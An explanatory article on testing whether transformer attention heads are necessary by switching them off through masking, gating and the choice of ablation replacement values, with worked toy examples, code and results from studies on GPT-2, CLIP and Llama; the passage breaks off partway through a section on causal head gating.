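# Soft pruning of attention heads as a test of necessity

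## Attention heads and the idea of testing them by removal

An attention head is a small unit inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models and many image models. Each layer of a transformer has several heads side by side, so even a small model can have more than a hundred. Researchers often claim that certain heads matter for a particular ability, such as copying a word from earlier in a text or recognising animals in photographs. Soft pruning tests such a claim by switching those heads off in the finished model, without rebuilding or retraining it, then switching off other heads for comparison and checking which removal harms the ability more. *Pruning the Paradox* (Madasu, Lal and Howard, 2025) applies this test to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) uses the same kind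 of test on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI.

### What one head computes

A transformer first splits a text into tokens (words or parts of words), or an image into square patches. For each of these pieces, or positions, it keeps a list of numbers that the layers update one after another. This list is the running state, which most papers call the residual stream. In each layer, the attention heads first add information from other positions, and then a small feed-forward network transforms each position separately and adds its result. No layer overwrites the state, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes as the sum of the input's first encoding and the outputs of all the layers so far.

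Let $x_t$ be the running state at position $t$, a vector of $d$ numbers. Head $h$ multiplies it by three learned matrices, $W_Q^h$, $W_K^h$ and $W_V^h$, to get a query, a key and a value, each a shorter vector of $d_{\text{head}}$ numbers:

$$q_t^h = W_Q^h x_t, \qquad k_t^h = W_K^h x_t, \qquad v_t^h = W_V^h x_t.$$

The query and the keys settle how much position $t$ takes from each position $s$. The head forms the dot product of the query at $t$ with the key at $s$ (multiply entry by entry, then add up), and a function called softmax turns these scores into attention weights, positive numbers that sum to 1:

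$$a_{t,s}^h = \frac{\exp\left(q_t^h \cdot k_s^h / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\right)}{\sum_{u} \exp\left(q_t^h \cdot k_u^h / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\right)}.$$

Here $u$ runs over every position open to $t$. In an image model that is usually the whole image; in a language model such as GPT-2 it is $t$ itself and whatever came before. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$ keeps the scores from growing with the length of the vectors. The head's result is then the weighted sum of the values:

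$$r_t^h = \sum_{s} a_{t,s}^h \, v_s^h.$$

Apart from notation, these formulas are the same as those in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer. Its base model had a running state of 512 numbers and eight heads per layer, with 64 numbers for each head.

The results are too short to add to the state directly. Vaswani and colleagues laid the results of all $H$ heads end to end and multiplied the long vector by one matrix, the output projection $W_O$. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that one can cut this matrix into blocks, one block $W_O^h$ per head, and get exactly the same answer by sending each head through its own block and adding up:

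$$x_t' = x_t + \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^h \, r_t^h,$$

where $x_t'$ is the state after the attention step. Removal at the level of single heads makes sense because of this sum. Each head contributes a term of its own, and one can drop a term without touching the others in that layer. (Later layers do change, since they take the altered state as their input.)

The formulas leave out layer normalisation, which rescales the state. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also omit it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, on the grounds that for a fixed input it roughly multiplies everything by one factor. Switching a head off changes the state and therefore that factor, so the additive picture is a slight idealisation. Some newer models, such as Llama 3, use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values, but each head still has its own queries and its own term in the sum.

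### The mask variable, with a toy layer

To remove heads in experiments, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, put a mask variable $\xi_h$ in front of each term:

$$x_t' = x_t + \sum_{h=1}^{H} \xi_h \, W_O^h \, r_t^h, \qquad \xi_h \in \{0, 1\}.$$

When every $\xi_h$ is 1, the model is unchanged. Setting one $\xi_h$ to 0 switches off head $h$, and setting it back to 1 restores the head, because the learned weights have not changed. A head's output can also be replaced with something other than zero. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) lets the multiplier take any value between 0 and 1.

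A layer with two heads, A and B, is enough to show how the mask works. The example has two positions, with running states $x_1 = (4, 0)$ and $x_2 = (0, 2)$, and we will follow what happens at position 2.

Head A has the query 1.10 there, and its keys at positions 1 and 2 are 1 and 0. The scores are therefore 1.10 and 0, which softmax turns into weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Its values are the first entries of the two states, 4 and 0, so $r^A = 0.75 \times 4 + 0.25 \times 0 = 3$. Head B has a query of 0, so its scores tie and its weights are both 0.5. Its values are the second entries, 0 and 2, so $r^B = 1$. Let A's block of the output projection be $(1, 1)$ and B's be $(2, -1)$. Head A then adds $(3, 3)$, head B adds $(2, -1)$, and the new state is $(0, 2) + (3, 3) + (2, -1) = (5, 4)$. Suppose the model outputs "yes" when the first number is larger than the second, and "no" otherwise.

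| $\xi_A$ | $\xi_B$ | New state | First minus second | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (5, 4) | 1 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | (2, 1) | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | (3, 5) | −2 | no |
| 0 | 0 | (0, 2) | −2 | no |

Head A attends more selectively than head B and adds a larger vector, but switching it off changes neither the answer nor the margin. Switching off head B, which spreads its attention evenly, flips the answer. A reader could not have predicted these results from the attention weights.

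### Why attention patterns and decoded information fall short

Attention weights are still tempting evidence because one can draw them as a map over a sentence or picture. Vaswani and colleagues already suggested that attention might make models easier to interpret, and printed examples of heads whose patterns seemed to follow sentence structure.

A token's attention weight is only one factor in what a head passes on, so a large weight on a value close to zero contributes almost nothing. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, found this in models that take both images and text. In several of these models, a few image tokens take 29 to 77 percent of the attention over the image but supply only 3 to 16 percent of the size of the attention output. When the researchers edited the keys so that these tokens lost their attention, accuracy changed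 by at most three points. In the Gemma-4 models, however, tokens with the same signature carry values of ordinary size and dominate the output of their layers. The attention maps look alike in both cases, so a reader can't tell from a map alone whether a heavily attended token contributes much to the output.

In a similar, older dispute, Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) took a classifier that had judged a film review negative, with most of its attention on the word "waste", and constructed a very different set of weights that gave the same score of 0.01. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the parameters that compute them, as if each weight could take any value. The objection is fair, though Wiegreffe and Pinter's own tests also found alternative weights, by training a model to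 produce them. As *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) notes, most of the debate concerned simple text classifiers with a single attention mechanism, so for transformers it serves only as a warning.

More direct evidence for transformers comes from an artificial task, predicting how a string of nested brackets continues. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) proved that a layer's attention pattern can be nearly random while the network still does the task. They also trained networks that were all at least 97 percent accurate. These mostly lacked the pattern one might expect from the textbook solution, which keeps track of the last bracket still open and so suggests that a head would attend to it.

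Decoding has a similar weakness. A researcher trains a small separate model, a probe, to predict some fact from a head's output or from the running state. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but Nam and colleagues stress that this does not show that the model uses it for its task. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) tested both presence and use. Probes could recover how deeply the brackets were nested, but deleting the directions in the running state that carried this depth did not hurt performance on the harder versions of the task. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.014 for a random link. These networks therefore had the textbook attention pattern and depended on it, but it took an intervention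 to establish the dependence. The models are tiny, with two layers of one head each, and further experiments suggested that the depth information does feed into the attention step, so it would be too strong to call that information unused.

Both methods can also miss parts of a model that matter. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies image transformers that count objects. A probe recovers little about the count from some tokens in the middle layers, yet replacing their contents with those from another image flips the answer. In the final layer, the count is easy to decode but no longer affects the prediction. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), which studies models that flatter their users, describes a head that none of six measures of attention and output flagged as notable and that only removal revealed.

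Attention patterns are still a decent source of guesses about which heads matter. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) found that removing heads that send most of their attention to the first token has little effect. But to say that a model uses a head is to make a claim about what would happen without it, and the direct way to check that claim is to remove the head. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe the field as having moved from visualizing attention to intervening on heads. Huang ranks the kinds of evidence from lowest to highest: correlation, decodability, the effect of an intervention, a task-specific contribution, and an account of the mechanism. Removing a head does not by itself establish either of the last two.

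### Pruning for size and removal as a test

Engineers also remove heads to make a model smaller or faster, and they count a small drop in performance as success. When a researcher removes a head to test whether it is necessary, a small drop is evidence against the claim that it is.

Michel and colleagues pursued both aims in one paper, which may be why readers conflate them. They masked heads in a translation model and in BERT, a language model from Google, to learn what the heads contributed, and found that they could remove most heads individually with little loss in performance. This result is encouraging for compression, but it undercuts claims that any one of those heads is essential. Separately, they deleted half of BERT's heads, and the model processed up to 17.5 percent more examples per second. Masking alone does not speed up the model, because the computer still calculates the head's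 result before multiplying it by zero.

Papers use the term "soft pruning" for methods with different aims, so the name alone doesn't show whether a paper is testing what a model relies on. *Interpretability-Guided Soft Pruning of Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes a method that trains an image model while gradually selecting its most important heads, then trains it further with only those heads. Because of this further training, the final accuracy shows how well a few heads can serve after adapting, not what the original model relied on. Madasu and colleagues also call their method soft pruning, but they leave CLIP's architecture unchanged and switch heads off only to see what stops working.

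### The test in four steps

Call the difference between the intact model's performance and its performance with some heads off the drop. The test then goes as follows.

1. Name the target heads, the ones that supposedly matter, and say what picked them out.
2. Switch them off and measure the drop.
3. Switch off a comparison set, other heads removed in the same way, and measure that drop.
4. Compare the two drops.

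Madasu and colleagues picked the CLIP heads whose text descriptions all fitted a single concept, and compared them with heads whose descriptions had little in common and with five random sets of the same size. Huang picked five of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small by their effect on half of the examples, measured their effect on the other half, and compared them with 1,000 random sets of five. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) selects heads sensitive to the content or the abstract form of a problem, removes more and more of them, up to half the heads in the model, and compares each step with five random sets.

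The third step is the easiest to skimp on, and an appendix to *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) shows what can go wrong. Switching off one head cut a model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 60.4 to 2.6 percent, while removing three random heads from the early layers, one at a time, made almost no difference on average. In that model, the head looks indispensable. In a second, larger model, switching off the corresponding head cut accuracy from 68.8 to 1.4 percent, but removing one of the three random heads also lowered it by 45 points. Perhaps early heads in that model are risky to remove in general, but three random heads are too few to tell. The paper draws no conclusion and calls for testing 10 to 20 random heads from each band of layers.

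The four steps test necessity. A component is necessary for a behaviour if performance fails without it, under stated conditions. A set of components is sufficient if performance holds up when the model keeps only those components. In the toy layer above, head B is both necessary and sufficient for the answer "yes", and head A is neither. Barez and colleagues pair necessity with removal experiments, and sufficiency with experiments that transplant a component's activity from a run that has the relevant information into one that lacks it. The stated conditions include how the component is switched off. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) sets the outputs of heads to zero in models trained to reason, so it treats a large drop in performance as evidence only of necessity under complete removal.

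## How to switch a head off without rebuilding the model

A researcher can switch a head off by replacing its output while the model runs. The replacement value and the point in the layer where the researcher inserts it can each change the result of the test.

### What "soft pruning" can mean

Madasu and colleagues soft-prune attention heads by masking them temporarily. They set the chosen heads' attention weights to zero while the trained CLIP model classifies images, and they do no further training. The pruning is "soft" because the mask can be removed.

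Nam and colleagues use the word for a graded operation, in which they multiply the result of head $h$ by a gate $g_h$ between 0 and 1 just before the output projection. A gate of 1 leaves the head unchanged, a gate of 0 has the same effect as the mask, and values in between shrink the head's contribution without changing its direction. In the toy layer from the previous section, setting head B's gate to $g$ gives the new state $(3 + 2g,\; 5 - g)$, so the answer stays "yes" only while $g$ is above two thirds.

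Partial settings can have visible effects in real models too. In a small mathematics model, *Thinking Sparks!* halved the output of one group of heads. The score on the AIME 2024 competition fell from 13.3 to 3.3 percent, while the score on MATH, an easier set of problems, rose from 56 to 63. (AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the fall amounts to about three of them.)

An older use of soft pruning comes from convolutional networks, image models in which each layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. He, Kang and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Filter Pruning for Accelerating Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, prune while the network is still training. After each pass through the training data, they set a fixed share of every layer's filters to zero, choosing the ones with the smallest weights. These filters can become nonzero again during the next pass. When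 training ends, they remove the filters that are still zero and build the smaller network. They contrast this with "hard" pruning, which never updates a filter again after pruning it.

Soft pruning works well as compression. He and colleagues cut the computation in a large network called ResNet-101 by 42 percent, and accuracy rose slightly. But the network adjusted to the pruning during training, so its final accuracy doesn't show whether an ordinary, finished network needs the pruned filters.

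All of these differ from deleting a head, which means taking its parameters out of the model for good. Oddly, the difference does not lie in the model's immediate answers. Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, proves for feed-forward networks that holding a unit at a constant gives exactly the same output as deleting it and adjusting the next layer's bias, the fixed vector that the layer adds to its result. The output projection is a linear step of the same kind, so the argument carries over to heads. If $b$ is the projection's bias and head $k$'s result is a constant vector $c$ at every position, then

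$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^h r_t^h + b \;=\; \sum_{h \neq k} W_O^h r_t^h + \left(b + W_O^k c\right).$$

The right-hand side has a new bias and no longer contains head $k$. When $c$ is zero, the bias stays the same. A model with a zero mask therefore behaves exactly as it would if the head were removed without retraining.

Deletion and masking differ more in practice. Deletion saves computation, but undoing it requires a saved copy of the weights. In models with grouped-query attention, deleting one head's key and value matrices also damages the other heads that share them. In *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026) mask one head at a time on a few hundred reasoning problems, measure how much the model's loss rises, and then remove the mask. Afterwards they permanently set individual weights to zero, sparing the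 heads that mattered most. They avoid removing whole heads because their models, Llama-3 and Mistral, use grouped-query attention.

### Why the mask goes before the output projection

In most implementations, the results of all the heads in a layer exist side by side only briefly, in the long vector $z_t = (r_t^1, \dots, r_t^H)$ that the layer multiplies by the output projection. Write $y_t$ for the product. Leaving out the bias, its $i$-th entry, or channel, is

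$$y_{t,i} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{j} \left(W_O^h\right)_{ij} \, r_{t,j}^h.$$

Every channel of $y_t$ is a sum over all the heads. Setting head $k$'s slice of $z_t$ to zero removes the terms with $h = k$ from every channel and keeps all the others. The mask variable $\xi_k$ represents this intervention.

If the researcher instead zeroes the $k$-th slice of $y_t$, after the multiplication, every head loses its contribution to those channels, while head $k$ still contributes to the rest. GPT-2 small has 768 channels and 12 heads, so each slice is 64 channels wide and head $k$ stays active in the other 704. The two interventions would be equivalent only if each head wrote exclusively to its own 64 channels, and the architecture doesn't require this.

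In the toy layer, each head's result is a single number, so each slice is one channel. The intact layer adds $(5, 2)$ to the state $(0, 2)$.

| Head to switch off | Where the zero goes | Layer adds | New state | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | (5, 2) | (5, 4) | yes |
| A | before the projection | (2, −1) | (2, 1) | yes |
| A | after the projection | (0, 2) | (0, 4) | no |
| B | before the projection | (3, 3) | (3, 5) | no |
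| B | after the projection | (5, 0) | (5, 2) | yes |

Intervening after the projection reverses both conclusions: head A now looks necessary and head B looks dispensable.

This mistake is easy to make because software libraries return the attention layer's output as a single array. In GPT-2 that array has the same width as $z_t$, so the faulty code runs without an error message. Huang found this mistake while auditing an existing program. In GPT-2, the faulty code picked out a completely different set of important heads.

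You can also compute $W_O^h r_t^h$ for each head separately and zero that longer vector, as *Thinking Sparks!* does in its formal definition. The result is the same because the projection maps a zero slice to a zero contribution.

### Zeroing attention weights, scores or parameters

A researcher can also intervene earlier, inside the head. There, "attention" can refer to two sets of numbers, and zeroing one has a very different effect from zeroing the other.

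The softmax outputs the attention weights $a_{t,s}^h$. Setting them all to zero makes the weighted sum of the values zero, so the head adds nothing, just as if its slice were zeroed before the projection. Madasu and colleagues write that they disable heads by zeroing out attention weights, which fits an intervention after the softmax.

The scores are what goes into the softmax. Setting them all to zero does not silence the head, because the exponential of zero is 1. With $n$ positions open to $t$,

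$$a_{t,s}^h = \frac{e^0}{\sum_u e^0} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad r_t^h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_s v_s^h.$$

Zeroing a head's attention scores makes it attend to everything equally and pass on the average of the values. In an image model, this average summarizes the whole picture, which may be quite useful to later layers. Zeroing the scores therefore tests whether the model needs the head's selectivity, which is a reasonable question but narrower than whether it needs the head.

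In the toy layer, setting head A's scores to zero gives it weights of 0.5 and 0.5, so its result falls from 3 to 2 and the answer remains "yes". Doing the same to head B changes nothing, since its scores were already zero. Head B is the only head the model needs, but a researcher who zeroed scores would conclude that the model can do without it.

Zeroing a head's parameters flattens its attention in the same way. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, pruned whole heads in GPT-2 by setting their query, key and value weights to zero, along with their blocks of the output projection. With the query and key weights at zero, every position gets the same score, so softmax spreads the attention evenly. The test sentences introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and break off as John gives something to someone, so the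 right next word is "Mary". The pruned heads put 0.067 of their attention on the name that occurs once and 0.133 on the name that occurs twice, about what even attention over 15 tokens would give.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka also zeroed the output blocks, so these heads contributed nothing to the running state. Zeroing only the query and key weights would have left the heads active, passing on averages over tokens. Even with the output blocks zeroed, the pruned heads' attention still enters any statistic that averages over heads. With 70 percent of the heads pruned, the effective number of tokens a head attended to, averaged over all heads, rose from 11.4 to roughly 51. Much of that rise comes directly from the pruned heads, not from a change in how the surviving heads work.

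Sheth and colleagues place their mask after the attention step because disturbing the queries, keys or values would change the attention pattern and mix that effect with the loss of the head's output. Each head also has its own slice of the input to the output projection, even in models where heads share keys and values.

### Code, and two checks on it

Libraries such as PyTorch let a researcher attach a hook, a function that runs whenever data enters or leaves a chosen part of the model. A simplified version of the code looks like this.

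```
def switch_off(layer, heads, value):
    width  = layer.output_projection.input_width
    d_head = width / layer.number_of_heads

    def hook(z):                     # batch × positions × width
        z = copy(z)
        for h in heads:              # heads numbered from 0
            z[:, :, h*d_head : (h+1)*d_head] = value[h]
        return z

    return attach_before(layer.output_projection, hook)

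handle    = switch_off(layer, heads=[3, 7], value={3: 0, 7: 0})
score_off = evaluate(model, data)
handle.remove()
```

A gate multiplies the slice by $g_h$ instead of overwriting it. The code computes the slice width from the projection's input. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) does the same, and its method also covers models with grouped-query attention. Dividing the width of the running state by the number of heads works for GPT-2 but fails in models where the running state and the projection's input have different widths.

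A first check is whether the hook changes only the right numbers. Before every experiment, Huang runs automatic tests on a small version of GPT-2. They confirm that the hook zeroes exactly the requested slice of the projection's input and leaves all other channels unchanged, and that removing the hook restores the original output exactly. A change in the model's predictions is not enough evidence that the hook works, because Huang's tests also confirm that the misplaced hook changes the predictions while leaving the projection's input untouched. Subtracting the layer's output with the head off from its output with the head on is a direct way to catch a misplaced hook. The difference should equal $W_O^h r_t^h$. For head A in the toy layer, it does, since $(5, 2) - (2, -1) = (3, 3)$.

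The other check is to switch off every head. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* removes heads cumulatively in several different orders, and all the orders must give the same performance once no heads are left. If they don't, some order has skipped or repeated a head. A stricter version compares the result with a model whose attention layers output only their biases, which would also expose slices of the wrong width. Switching off every head is a poor test of where the hook sits, though, because zeroing every slice after the projection also removes all the heads' contributions, so the faulty code can pass.

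The code overwrites the head's output at every position, but Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, put a fixed padding token at the start of each text and leave the head's output there unchanged. Since that token is always the same and nothing precedes it, the output at that position carries no information about the text. Other positions may still rely on attending to it when nothing else is relevant. Zero ablation may therefore remove slightly different things in different papers.

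### What to put in place of the head's output

Zero is the simplest replacement, but later layers were trained alongside this head, so a zero output may still convey information to them. Li and Janson compare zero with several alternatives. Let $r^h(x)$ be the head's result on input $x$, omitting the position for brevity, and let $x'$ be another input drawn independently from the same data.

| Method | Replacement for $r^h(x)$ |
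|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $0$ |
| Mean ablation | $\mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[r^h(x')\right]$ |
| Resampling | $r^h(x')$ |
| Optimal ablation | the constant $a^*$ that minimises the average loss |

None of these replacements depends on $x$, so none can tell later layers anything about the input at hand. They differ in what else they remove or add. *Thinking Sparks!* splits a head's output into two parts,

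$$r^h(x) = \mu^h + \delta^h(x),$$

where $\mu^h$ is the average over many inputs and $\delta^h(x)$ is the deviation on this one.

**Zero ablation** removes both parts. Suppose that head B in the toy layer gave the result 1 on every input. It would carry no information, but zeroing it would still flip the answer because the rest of the model depends on that constant 1. Huang points out that an output of exactly zero also never occurred in training, so part of the measured drop may come from the unfamiliar value. Models trained with dropout, which randomly sets components to zero during training, can be an exception. Li and Janson note that if the dropout covered the components in question, the model has learned to treat their zeros as neutral. But such training also encourages components to duplicate one another's work, which makes it harder to trace an ability to a few of them.

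**Mean ablation** removes $\delta^h(x)$ and keeps $\mu^h$, so it would not change the constant head B. The mean has a typical overall level, which usually keeps the model closer to normal operation than a zero does, but it may be a value that no actual input produces. For example, a head that outputs $+1$ on half the inputs and $-1$ on the rest has a mean of 0. Li and Janson show that the mean is the best possible constant if later layers respond linearly to the head and the loss is the squared error. Real transformers are far from linear, so in general the mean may be a poor choice.

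The mean also depends on the data used to compute it. For their tests on GPT-2, Li and Janson averaged over 20,000 samples, separately for each token position. Only one prompt may be long enough to reach the last positions, and the average there is then that prompt's own output, which still contains the information the ablation should remove. Li and Janson therefore pooled all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

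**Resampling** replaces $\delta^h(x)$ with $\delta^h(x')$, the head's output on a different input. The head really produces every value inserted this way, but the value describes the wrong input. Li and Janson distinguish between deleting information and "spoofing", or inserting false information. In their example, a classifier has two possible inputs with opposite labels and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. Without the component's information, it should ideally give each label a probability of one half, for a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69. With the component's output from the other input, it gives the wrong label a probability of 1, and the loss is infinite. The infinite loss is misleading if a researcher wants to know what happens without the head. Resampling can also produce combinations that never occur in training, such as one head indicating one name while the rest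 of the model indicates another.

**Optimal ablation** looks for the constant that does the least harm. Let $M(x)$ be the intact model's prediction, let $M(x; a)$ be the prediction with the head's result fixed at $a$, and let $\mathcal{L}$ measure how far the second is from the first. Then

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathcal{L}\big(M(x; a),\, M(x)\big)\right].$$

No other method in the table can give a lower average loss than $a^*$. Zero and the mean are constants, and $a^*$ is the constant with the lowest average loss. Resampling draws a random value independent of $x$, so its expected loss is an average of the losses of constants, which cannot be lower than the smallest of them. Li and Janson argue that any loss the other methods show above this minimum must come from spoofing, because $a^*$ carries no more information about the input than their replacement values do.

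The constant has no formula, so it has to be learned by training. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of locating components, starts from the mean and adjusts it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps, stopping early if the loss on separate data no longer improves. It minimises the loss on the correct answers, whereas Li and Janson measure the distance from the intact model's predictions. If the intact model makes mistakes, removing a head can improve the loss on correct answers, but it can't improve on the intact model's match with its own predictions, which is already perfect.

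Optimal ablation is the most cautious choice for a test of necessity, because it uses the constant that lets the model perform best without the head. The constant contains no information about the individual input, but it is fitted to task data, so it may slightly improve performance on its own, for instance by favouring common answers. A constant that suits one head while all the others are working may not suit it once four more are off, so a test of several heads needs their constants to be fitted together.

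Li and Janson doubt that replacements should be ranked by how far they take the model from its training conditions. The components of a model are so closely tied to one another that changing almost any of them, by any method, creates a combination that never occurred in training. Some of these combinations are harmless, because later layers treat the new value just like the old one. A value that did occur in training can still mislead, as in the example of the classifier.

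### How much the replacement changes the result

The choice of replacement matters a great deal on one well-studied task. Li and Janson tested GPT-2 small on the sentences about Mary and John, removing each of its 144 heads and 12 feed-forward networks in turn. Their reference method was counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. Because the grammar and most of the words stay the same, this should cause little incidental damage, but it works only where researchers can construct such matched pairs.

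| Replacement | Average loss from removal | Median share of that loss that remains under optimal ablation | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resampling | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, replacing the zero with the best constant removes almost nine tenths of the loss under zero ablation. Zero ablation and mean ablation also rank the parts of GPT-2 noticeably differently for this task, and zero ablation agrees least with the counterfactual reference. These figures pool heads with feed-forward networks, so the averages for heads alone could be different.

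In a larger model, the choice between zeros and means made little difference. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) identified five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that matter for mathematics and removed them by replacing their outputs with zeros or with means. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with the standard deviation over four random samples of the data. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics word problems, and the general score averages four tests of language and knowledge.

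| Replacement | GSM8K | Arithmetic | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −40.6 ± 6.8 | −60.2 ± 4.3 | −1.0 ± 0.8 |
| Mean | −36.3 ± 5.9 | −55.4 ± 9.4 | −1.0 ± 0.5 |

The zeros did slightly more damage than the averages on both mathematics tests, but the difference was smaller than the spread between samples. So most of the drop must come from losing what these heads contribute on particular inputs, and only a small part can come from a zero output being unusual. This fits what the heads seem to do. Two of the five account for most of the drop, and earlier research cited by Bair and colleagues found that in a sum, one of them tends to attend to the first number and the other to the second. Either replacement makes a head that picks out the numbers in a problem useless, because an average of many numbers doesn't help with the current problem. The two replacements may not have such similar effects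 on heads with a less specific job, and Bair and colleagues compared them for only one set of heads in one model.

*Thinking Sparks!* found mean ablation less helpful. It compares "reasoning heads", which became active when the model was trained to reason, with heads that were active only in the original model. In a pilot on problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), replacing five heads of either kind with their means lowered the score from about 60 to about 50. This barely separated the two groups, and the study then used zeros throughout. It argues that a good average requires comparable inputs, and that long mathematical solutions differ too much in length, content and stage of reasoning, so their mean may not represent a sensible neutral state at any point.

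That is a fair reason to distrust those particular means, but the pilot result could also mean that the two groups matter about equally for AMC. In the main experiments, which used zeros, the score fell from 66.2 to 59.0 without the reasoning heads and to 53.0 without the original model's heads. Zeros therefore separated the groups, but the reasoning heads mattered less on this test. Those experiments used sets of about five to ten heads, which may not match the pilot's. If a researcher chooses a replacement only after seeing which one separates the groups, some of the separation may come from that choice. Fixing the replacement in advance, or reporting both, is safer. A large drop with zeros and a small one with well-matched means would suggest that the model depends mainly on the head's constant output, as in the example of head B, and much less on anything the head extracts from the input.

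## Learning how far each head can be turned down

Switching heads off by hand works well when a researcher already suspects a few of them. It is less practical for searching all the heads for the ones a task needs, because heads interact and even GPT-2 small has $2^{144}$ possible on-off settings. A researcher can instead attach a gate to every head and fit all the gates together by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts them to reduce a loss. Fully closing a gate is equivalent to zero ablation and has the same drawbacks.

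### Early versions, in a translation model and BERT

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, fitted gates to a model that translates English into Russian. The model has an encoder, which reads the English sentence, and a decoder, which writes the Russian one. The encoder has 48 heads, eight in each of six layers. Each head got one gate $g_h$, with the same setting for every sentence. They aimed to close as many gates as possible without hurting the translations.

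The obvious penalty is the number of gates that are not zero, known as the $L_0$ norm. Gradient descent can't use this count directly, because lowering a gate from 0.8 to 0.7 leaves the count unchanged and so gives no slope to follow. Voita and colleagues therefore made the gates random during training. Each gate draws its value from a "hard concrete" distribution, which one builds by taking a distribution between 0 and 1, stretching it slightly past both ends, and moving whatever falls outside back to exactly 0 or exactly 1. A gate then has a real chance of being exactly 0, and that chance changes smoothly with the distribution's parameters $\phi_h$. The new penalty is the expected number of open gates:

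$$\mathcal{L}(\theta, \phi) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{translation}}(\theta, \phi) + \lambda \sum_h \big(1 - P(g_h = 0 \mid \phi_h)\big).$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's ordinary weights, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for an open gate. Almost every gate ended up nearly always open or nearly always closed, so the researchers could replace the random gates with a fixed mask.

Removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered the BLEU score, which measures how closely a translation matches human ones, by 0.15 from about 29.6. On film subtitles, keeping four heads was enough to stay within 0.25 BLEU of the full model. The heads that remained longest tended to have recognisable functions, such as attending to the next word or linking a verb to its subject.

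The encoder's weights kept training while the gates closed, so the original model may still have relied on some of the other 38 heads. Voita and colleagues froze the decoder so that it could not take over the encoder heads' functions, but functions still shifted among the encoder heads. Some heads that had tracked word positions began to track grammatical relations as well, so a surviving head may be doing what another head did before pruning.

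Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2021), in *Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads*, found it hard to control the number of surviving heads through $\lambda$. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.0009 to 0.0014 cut the number from 30 to 11. Their own method lets the user set the number $K$ of heads to keep. Each head has a learned importance score. At every training step, the method adds random noise to the logarithms of the scores and softly selects the $K$ highest, producing gates that sum to $K$. The selection sharpens during training until exactly $K$ heads remain.

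### Causal head gating, step by step

Nam and colleagues designed causal head gating for studying a finished model, so they freeze all of its weights. The only numbers they fit are the gates, one per head, which takes minutes even in a model with billions of parameters. The researcher supplies prompts $x$ with target texts $y$, and a target can be as long as a full solution to a mathematics problem. The loss is

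$$\mathcal{L}(G) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x; G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_h \sigma^{-1}(g_h), \qquad \sigma^{-1}(g) = \log\frac{g}{1-g},$$

where $G$ is the full set of gates. The first term is small when the gated model gives the target texts a high probability. The function in the second term is strongly negative for a gate near 0 and strongly positive for a gate near 1. A positive $\lambda$ therefore rewards open gates, and a negative $\lambda$ rewards closed ones. Nam and colleagues clip this function at both ends and keep the push small, so that the first term dominates wherever a head matters to the task.

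The fitting has three stages.

1. Fit the gates with $\lambda = 0$, so that only the task moves them.
2. From those values, fit again with a positive $\lambda$, which pushes every gate towards 1. Call a head's resulting gate $G^+$.
3. Go back to the values from the first stage and fit with a negative $\lambda$, which pushes every gate towards 0. Call the result $G^-$.

Because both later fits start from the same place, a difference between $G^+$ and $G^-$ should reflect the push and not two unrelated searches.

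The first stage alone cannot separate useful heads from idle ones, as the toy layer shows. Add a third head, C, that contributes $(0, 0.5)$ to the state. The model answers "yes" when the first number exceeds the second, and with gates on all three heads the margin between the numbers is

$$m = 3g_B - 0.5\,g_C - 2.$$

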